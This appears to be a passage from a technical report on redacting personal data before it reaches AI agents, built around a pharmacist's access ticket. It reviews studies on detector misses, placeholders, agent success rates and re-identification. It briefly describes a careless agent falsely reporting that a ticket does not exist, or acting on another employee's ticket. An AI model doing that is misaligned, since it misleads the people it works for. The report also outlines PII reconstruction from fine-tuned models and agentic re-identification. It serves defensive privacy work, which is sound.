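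None of these options removes links that run through the rest of the text. If two tickets both contain 7f3a-c2e9, a reader can connect them even if every name is a plain [PERSON]. A company that wants unlinked documents therefore has to look for repeated values of every kind, including ones no detector would call PII. Even then, the documents may not meet the EDPB's No Linkage criterion, which also covers other holders' datasets.

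### Device 7f3a-c2e9

In the pharmacist's ticket, the device code appears in the same sentence as her staff number and shows which machine she used. In that context, the code is part of her personal data for her employer, even if thirty colleagues use the same machine.

If the code appears alone in another log, the number of people who use the device matters more. If the device is a laptop that the employer issued to the pharmacist, the employer can trace the code to her through its equipment list. Each log entry about her use of the laptop is therefore personal data for the employer. The EDPB similarly says that a hardware address can identify a device and, through it, the person using it.

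Suppose instead that the device is a shared computer in the dispensary. Zuiderveen Borgesius discusses a similar case, an advertising cookie on a computer in an internet café, and concludes that a profile built from many customers' browsing is probably not personal data. But the employer has more information than the advertising network. If the log shows the shared computer in use at 3 a.m. and the rota shows one pharmacist on duty, the employer can use the time and the code together to identify her. The Department of Justice gave a similar reason for keeping IP addresses on its list, saying that even a shared address can help narrow down who someone is.

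Whether a device code is personal data for an outside recipient depends on what the recipient can do with it. An independent analyst who receives only device codes and fault counts, and who can't get the equipment list or contact the users, probably holds anonymous data. A security company, however, might decide for its own purposes which devices to block. If only the pharmacist uses the laptop, the company can single her out and cut off her access without learning her name, so the code is probably personal data for the company.

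A detector with a device label, or a pattern for two groups of four characters, can find 7f3a-c2e9 in the text. The employer then has to check the equipment list to see who uses the device. If the analyst doesn't need to know which faults came from the same machine, the employer should remove the code. Otherwise, the employer could replace it with a keyed hash made only for that analyst, who could still count the faults from each machine without seeing a code that also appears in the Wi-Fi and print logs.

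## How missed and excessive detections affect agents on company data

An agent acts on the values it reads, so a detector's mistakes can change what the agent does. Take the pharmacist's ticket again. She filed ticket 4829-1037 but now gets an error when she tries to view it. Her employer asks an agent to find out why E-48213 can't open the ticket and to write to her manager. A language model run by an outside provider plans the work, and software on the company's own machines runs the tools. If all goes well, the agent takes four steps:

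1. It fetches ticket 4829-1037 and reads which groups of staff may view it.
2. It looks up E-48213 in the staff directory and reads which groups her account belongs to.
3. It compares the two and finds that only Cork's day staff may view the ticket, while her account moved to the night group last week.
4. It emails a.byrne@example.com to explain what needs changing.

### The same task with three kinds of masking

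Suppose the company's detector covers only names and email addresses. The model receives this:

> Employee E-48213, the only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site, opened ticket 4829-1037 from device 7f3a-c2e9. Her manager is [PERSON], [EMAIL].

Both numbers are intact, so the first three steps work. The model has no address for the email, but the pharmacist's directory entry probably names her manager. If the detector doesn't check tool results, the lookup in step 2 gives the model the name and address that the mask had removed. The agent then finishes the task, but the provider receives all the data the company tried to hide.

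Now suppose the detector masks everything:

> Employee [ID], the only [SHIFT] [OCCUPATION] at the [SITE] site, opened ticket [ID] from device [ID]. Her manager is [PERSON], [EMAIL].

The ticket system has no ticket called "[ID]", so the agent fails at step 1. A careful agent would stop and ask for the number, but a less careful one might report that the ticket doesn't exist, or search for recent access problems and pick another employee's ticket.

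The third version uses placeholders that the company's software can turn back into real values:

> Employee [STAFF_1], the only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site, opened ticket [TICKET_1] from device [DEVICE_1]. Her manager is [PERSON_1], [EMAIL_1].

The model calls the tool with [TICKET_1], and the software replaces this placeholder with 4829-1037 just before the tool runs. The software then masks the result before the model sees it. In step 4 the model addresses its email to [EMAIL_1], and the software fills in the address. The agent can finish the task without the provider receiving the numbers, the name or the address, but the provider still learns that the ticket concerns the only night-shift pharmacist at Cork.

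This works only if the software recognises the same values in the tools' output. If its table contains "Aoife Byrne" and the directory returns "Byrne, Aoife", an exact-string search will miss the name, and the detector has to identify it again.

### Where a missed value goes

In the version that leaves the IDs readable, E-48213 reaches the provider in the first request. It usually goes out again with every later request, because agents add each message and tool result to a transcript and resend it to the model. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that prompts also end up in application logs and in traces, the step-by-step records developers keep for debugging.

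Tool results can add values to the transcript that nobody typed. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed a computer's running programs. One program's command line contained a secret key, which then stayed in the transcript for the rest of the session. File names can be just as revealing, as in the paper's example of a path that ends in "legal/layoff_bob.pdf".

Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, measured how far unmasked values spread. They ran 300 documents from the AI4Privacy collection through a simple agent that followed fixed rules, and counted how many of the labelled values appeared at each point:

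| Where the agent copied text | Share of labelled values readable there |
|---|---|
| Search queries | 48.7% |
| Tool calls | 74.8% |
| Memory | 100% |

Memory had the worst results because the agent saved nearly the whole text to it, while a search query contains only a few words. Another agent would produce different percentages, but most agents probably save more text to memory than they put in a search query.

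Masking before the first copy lowers all three figures. When Presidio masked text before it reached the agent, 52.2% of the exact identifiers remained readable, compared with 7.4% for a detector that Ma and colleagues trained. Their detector also masked more harmless text, keeping 80% of the non-sensitive text against Presidio's 97%. On a second collection, of recorded agent tasks, Presidio left 8.9% of identifiers readable and the trained detector left 1.8%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the data.

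If a detector misses one copy of a value, that copy can reveal what was masked elsewhere. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which takes agent tasks from real workplace sessions, had to repair web links that redaction had removed. In one case, it made the task usable again by recovering the link from another line of the same session, where it was still readable. Anyone with access to the logs could do the same.

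If a company later trains a model on its logs, the model can also reveal values the detector missed. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, trained models on medical and legal conversations that contained invented personal details, then tried to recover the details belonging to a named person. Knowing even a little about that person's situation made recovery substantially more likely. The attack requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which not every service provides.

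### How misses accumulate

The pharmacist's ticket contains only a few identifiers, but an agent that works through a week's tickets may process 50. If a detector's misses are independent, a recall of 0.98 gives it only a 36% chance of catching all 50 (0.98⁵⁰). A 95% chance would require a recall of about 0.999.

Real misses are rarely independent. A detector that always recognises 49 of the 50 values but misses the staff number also has a recall of 0.98 on this set, yet it leaks the staff number every time. In *LLM-Redactor*, for example, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) found that Presidio combined with a set of patterns left 79.8% of employee IDs readable in their synthetic texts. After they added a pattern for the format of those IDs, none were left readable. Adding a pattern is quick, but a company has to test the detector on its ID format to learn that it needs one.

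Another way to reduce misses is to keep a list of every value the detector has caught and mask all later occurrences by exact match, as *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does. Suppose the 50 identifiers are really ten values that each appear five times over a series of messages. With the list, the detector only has to catch the first occurrence of each value, so the chance of masking all 50 rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A miss on the first occurrence still counts, because the value has already left the company.

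### When the agent can query the staff directory

Pseudonymisation requires a company to keep the additional information that identifies people separate from the pseudonymised data. An agent that can query the staff directory has access to that information. It can turn E-48213 into a name with one lookup, even if the company keeps the ticket system and the directory on different servers with different passwords. If the model then receives the result unmasked, its provider has the name too.

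Replacing the staff number with [STAFF_1] doesn't fully prevent the agent from looking up the person's name, because the software restores the real number for any tool call it allows. The agent can also search by description, without the number. A query for pharmacists who work nights at Cork returns one record. The name stays hidden only if the detector catches it in the result.

Masking often leaves in descriptions that identify people by their circumstances, such as a chief financial officer whose wife works for a competitor. Agyemang and colleagues wrote 200 short texts that identify people only in this way. In a test on 20 of them, a small language model judged that the text still identified the same person or organisation after masking in 95% of cases, the same share as before.

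That figure may be too high. Ma and colleagues asked a language model a related question, whether readers could still learn a sensitive fact from masked text, and compared its answers with a person's. The two agreed about as often as they would by chance. The person judged that readers could still learn 24% to 53% of the facts under the four masking methods for which the paper reports rates, down from 100% in the original texts, based on 17 items per method. Masking seems to hide more than Agyemang and colleagues' judge suggests, but a substantial share of the facts remains exposed.

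Details that remain after anonymisation are more dangerous when an agent has a search tool. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests agents that check details left in anonymised interviews against the web. A staff directory makes the same search much easier because it lists every possible candidate with their job and site.

The company can reduce the risk by giving the agent narrower tools. The agent doesn't need to read the pharmacist's directory entry to solve her problem. One tool could take a staff number and a ticket number and return only the reason access failed. Another could send a message to an employee's manager without revealing who the manager is. The company should also restrict both tools to the staff number on the current ticket, or the agent could use them on every employee, one number at a time.

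With those limits, the agent once again can't access the directory. But the masked ticket is still personal data for the employer and, under the EDPB's draft, for a provider that acts as its processor.

### What excessive masking breaks

The most visible effect is a failed lookup, as with the ticket called "[ID]". *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names and places with numbered placeholders in several standard tests. Scores fell most on a test that depends on specific names, in which models answer questions from retrieved documents. On a test of truthfulness, all five models did as well as before or better.

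Placeholders can also cause an agent to mix up people. The scheme that Yashwant and colleagues use gives each distinct piece of text its own number. "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1], but "Andre" alone becomes [PERSON_2], so the model may treat one person as two. Two people can also end up with the same placeholder. If the pharmacist's manager and a technician are both called Aoife and sign their messages with only their first names, the agent may tell the pharmacist that her manager has promised to fix the account when the technician made the promise.

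Some products replace real values with realistic fakes, which can lead an agent to the wrong record. If the software changes E-48213 to E-51907 and fails to change it back, the directory may return a real employee unrelated to the ticket. Ma and colleagues tested this method on 200 tasks in which an agent had to write a final action, such as an email. On a scale from 0 to 3, a language model rated the agent's helpfulness at 2.42 without masking, 2.25 with Presidio's placeholders and 1.69 with fake values. They attribute the drop to the agent acting on the fake values.

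Fake values work much better in conversation than in database queries, because a reader can follow a story about a person with an invented name, but a query needs the real one. *Say Something Else* (2026) reports that replacing details with pseudonyms preserved 98.5% of usefulness across seven models, while removing them preserved 86.6%.

Agents also write to company systems, so a masking error can remain after the task ends. If the agent adds "[PERSON_2] approved the change" to a ticket and the software doesn't restore the name, the placeholder becomes part of the record. Agyemang and colleagues keep their table of real values only in memory and discard it after each request. This protects the values well, but nobody could later use the table to look up who [PERSON_2] was.

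### Tests with single prompts

Three studies from 2026 measure the drawbacks of masking without testing its effect on an agent. Their results are useful for judging detectors and text quality, but don't show whether an agent can still complete a task with tools.

Agyemang and colleagues compared eight ways of protecting prompts, using 1,300 synthetic texts with 4,014 labelled details. In a separate quality check, a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, answered both the original and the masked version of a prompt, and a judge model chose the better answer.

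| Prompts | Judge | Preferred the answer to the unmasked prompt | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | Qwen, the same model | 78% | 50 |
| Passwords and keys | Qwen, the same model | 80% | 50 |
| Personal details | Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 20 |

The judges clearly preferred the answers to unmasked prompts, but the samples are small. With 15 preferences out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. These figures measure how often the judge preferred an answer, not by how much, so they can't establish Agyemang and colleagues' claim that the loss of quality is modest. A judge might choose the unmasked version simply because it addresses someone by name, and that difference would disappear once the software replaced the placeholders with the original names. Larger models may also handle placeholders better than the two small ones used here.

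In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues tested the speed and accuracy of four detector designs on 100 short CVs they had generated. The CVs contained 900 personal details to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. Every design started with the CV owner's name. The "hybrid" designs use a language-processing model only to find names, and match patterns to find everything else. The fast version switches off the unneeded parts of the model.

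| Design | Personal details caught | Business terms kept | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The patterns missed all 100 names of people listed as references and caught everything else. Detection added little delay compared with a typical model call, which took 9,120 ms. Even Presidio added only 0.41% to that time.

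The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The generator drew the references from a pool of five names, so the model-based designs only had to recognise the same five unfamiliar people about 20 times each. Avoiding over-redaction also depended on a hand-made list of words to leave alone. Without it, the model-based designs would have masked "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Yashwant and colleagues expect some misses on real text and recommend that each project build its own list and test set. They left open whether placeholders affect the quality of the model's output.

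Saha, Röhr and Bießmann tested usefulness more directly with their masking tool, Redakto (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026). They trained classifiers on original texts and then ran them on masked ones. One task was to recognise a doctor's intention from a single remark. In the other, the classifier had to predict from a case description whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The court documents contained 86 private details on average. These are the average F1 scores for the court cases:

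| Masking | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Labels such as [PERSON] | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random characters | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| XXXX | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Masking lowered the score by at most 0.03. The drop wasn't much larger in documents with more private details, and the results for the doctors' remarks were similar. This is good evidence that a company can mask text before sorting or routing it. It is little evidence about agents, because whether a state violated someone's rights seldom depends on the applicant's name, but a ticket lookup depends entirely on the ticket number. The tool also changed "a 54-year-old female" to "a [DATE] female". A classifier of doctors' intentions can work without the age, but a dosing tool could not.

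### Tests with agents that call tools

Xia and Park's software, SlotGuard, uses reversible placeholders that keep the parts of a value a model needs for planning. For example, the placeholder for a path to Bob's layoff letter keeps the folder name "legal" and the ending ".pdf", so the model can still identify the file as a PDF in the legal folder.

They compared this with two simpler methods on 200 synthetic workflow tasks. "Generic" masking uses bare labels such as PATH. "Typed" placeholders combine a category with a code, and the software can turn them back into the original values.

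| Model | No masking | Generic | Typed | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic masking made the tasks almost impossible. Even with placeholders that the software could convert back to the original values, the tasks still failed most of the time, because the placeholders didn't show the model what kind of file or address it was handling. The tasks mostly concern file paths, server names and keys, so the figures may not carry over to staff numbers, which have no internal structure worth preserving. A second test, based on tasks from a simulated company, produced the same ranking, but it checked only whether the model picked the right file, not whether it finished the task.

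Yuan and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from a benchmark from start to finish, three times each. They compared a single cloud agent behind a pattern-based detector with their own design. In their design, a small model on the user's device finds the private values and checks each tool result, while a cloud model plans. Both designs turn placeholders back into real values for tool calls. The masked runs in the table hide standard identifiers such as names, email addresses and dates.

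| Tasks and design | Success without masking | Success with masking | Private values still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, cloud agent with patterns | 88.7% | 64.0% | 47.4% |
| Airline, PAAC | 84.7% | 64.7% | 5.6% |
| Retail, cloud agent with patterns | 59.6% | 31.3% | 21.8% |
| Retail, PAAC | 89.8% | 69.3% | 5.6% |

PAAC exposed far fewer values, but its success rate still fell by about 20 percentage points in both settings, so reversible placeholders can make agents less successful even with a much better detector. The pattern-based detector missed many identifiers, including order IDs, and also removed text the agent needed. PAAC's higher success on retail tasks has little to do with masking, because it was already 30 points ahead with masking off.

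It also matters when the software restores the values. Ma and colleagues compared restoring them while the agent was still planning with waiting until an authorised tool call. Early restoration left 51.0% of the protected values readable in the text released to the agent, and waiting left 1.6%. They report that the delay lowered helpfulness by 0.11 points, but their table gives the delayed version the higher score, 2.26 against 2.15. The difference is within the margin of error, so waiting doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness measurably. In a set of banking tasks with working tools, restoration succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases. At the lower end, a payment tool would sometimes receive a placeholder instead of an account number.

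Salesforce turned off masking for its Agentforce agents because it added delay and hindered planning, according to the company's *LLM Data Masking*, which also says that many customers had reported less accurate answers. An agent asked to find accounts similar to a given customer needs to know what that customer is like. Masking remains available for simpler features such as suggested replies, according to Salesforce's training page *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer*. Salesforce publishes no measurements and has a commercial interest in agents that work smoothly, but its account fits the results from Yuan and colleagues.

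### When to mask a span

Whether to mask a particular span depends on how likely it is to need protection and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the span needs protection. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving it readable when it needed protection, and C_mask the cost of masking it when it didn't. The expected costs are:

- Masking: (1 − *p*) × C_mask
- Leaving it readable: *p* × C_miss

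Masking is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, that is, when (1 − *p*) × C_mask < *p* × C_miss. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

Mask when *p* > C_mask / (C_mask + C_miss)

Suppose the pharmacist's directory entry includes her home address. The agent doesn't need it, so masking it by mistake would do almost no harm, say 1 unit, while a leak might do 50. The threshold is 1 / 51, or about 0.02, so the company should mask anything with more than about a 2% chance of being a home address.

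The agent can't do its job without the ticket number. If masking the number means that a person has to take over, the loss might be 20. If the number leaks to a provider that can't look up the ticket, the loss might be 5. The threshold for masking is then 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.8, so the company should leave the number readable unless it is more than 80% sure that the number needs protection.

These costs are invented, but they show why one threshold for all text works badly. Suppose *p* is 0.3 for both spans. Any single threshold then masks both or leaves both readable:

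| Choice | Address | Ticket number | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask both | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 14.7 |
| Leave both readable | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Mask only the address | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The rule holds only if masking does no harm when the span needs protection. That is true of the address but not of the ticket number, which the agent needs either way. For such a value, masking always does C_mask of harm, so the condition for masking becomes *p* > C_mask / C_miss. Here the threshold is 20 / 5 = 4, which no probability can exceed, so the company should never mask the ticket number irreversibly.

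With a reversible placeholder, masking does harm only when it makes the task fail. If placeholders make 2% of tasks fail, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and the threshold is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, so at *p* = 0.3 the company should use a placeholder. If they make 20% of tasks fail, roughly the drop in task success that Yuan and colleagues measured, the expected loss is 4 and the threshold is 0.8, so the company should leave the number readable. That drop came from masking many values at once, and masking a single ticket number would probably do less damage. A company has to measure its own failure rate before it can choose.

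The probability that a span needs protection, *p*, is harder to estimate than the costs. A detector's score reflects, at best, how likely the span is to fit a label. Someone who knows the recipient has to estimate how often spans with that label need protection from that recipient. If a detector gives a 95% probability that 4829-1037 is an account number, and the company estimates that 30% of such numbers need protection from this recipient, then *p* is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29.

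Yuan and colleagues treat excessive masking as an error that a company can recover from and a missed value as one that it can't. This is a sensible default for a chatbot, where the user notices a bad answer and asks again. The argument is weaker for agents, because excessive masking can lead an agent to email the wrong manager. That email can't be taken back either, and it may itself disclose personal data.

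### Rules for each recipient and task

An agent's tool calls make it easier to set rules by recipient, because the software knows which tool will receive each value. For the pharmacist's ticket, the employer could use these:

| Value | Model provider and logs | Ticket system | Staff directory | Email to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-48213 | placeholder | real value | real value | real value |
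| 4829-1037 | placeholder | real value | nothing | real value |
| Home address | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| A note that she was off sick | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The last row is the hardest to enforce. Suppose the pharmacist mentions in the ticket that she was off sick when her account changed groups. Her manager needs to know about the account, but a helpful agent might include the illness as background. A detector that masks names and numbers would leave that remark in. In the tasks that Ma and colleagues ran, placeholders from Presidio cut the share of exact identifiers in the agent's final action from 13.7% to 2.8%. According to the benchmark's own judge model, the share of tasks in which the agent revealed a secret fell only from 38.0% to 36.5%. With a larger agent model, however, most of the masking methods reduced such disclosures.

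Researchers have started to build tests around this kind of rule. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) attaches to each sensitive fact a list of the people allowed to know it, across 5,873 tasks involving email, calendars and notes. An agent can complete every task without telling anyone else. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) checks the logs of the systems that an agent calls, so it can detect when a tool has received something it shouldn't have, even if the final answer looks harmless. In *ArguShield* (2026), each value in a tool call has one of three labels: send it, ask the user first, or hold it back. Asking is useful when an agent chooses a new recipient mid-task.

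For an agent with five tools, a table of rules is better than a single threshold, because the table is short and no one threshold works for both home addresses and ticket numbers. A threshold is easier to maintain, since one person can set it in an afternoon and an auditor can check it. A table needs an owner who updates it whenever the agent gets a new tool, and an outdated rule can do as much damage as a bad threshold. A company could use the table for the tools it knows and apply a strict threshold to everything else.

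Some protections don't depend on detection. For example, an agent can't leak a home address from its directory tool if the tool never returns it. Salesforce relies on such access limits and on contracts that prohibit model providers from keeping data. It also plans to host some models inside its own network. The contracts don't cover the customer's own logs, which need separate rules.

Text processed locally never reaches the provider. Agyemang and colleagues had a small local model decide which prompts it could answer. It kept 94% of the prompts with personal details and 38% of those with program code on the local machine. With the rest masked and reworded, the provider could read 0.6% of the personal details in whole or in part. Agyemang and colleagues didn't check the quality of the local answers, which may have been poor. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with masking off, a small model working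 alone completed 49.3% of the airline tasks, compared with 88.7% for the cloud model. A company with its own servers could run a much larger open model and narrow that gap.

Much of the pharmacist's problem can be solved without a language model. A program on the company's machines can compare the groups on her account with the groups on the ticket and report that they don't match. The cloud model could then draft the email from one sentence, "An employee's account is in the wrong access group", and the program could add her staff number, the ticket number and the manager's address before sending it.
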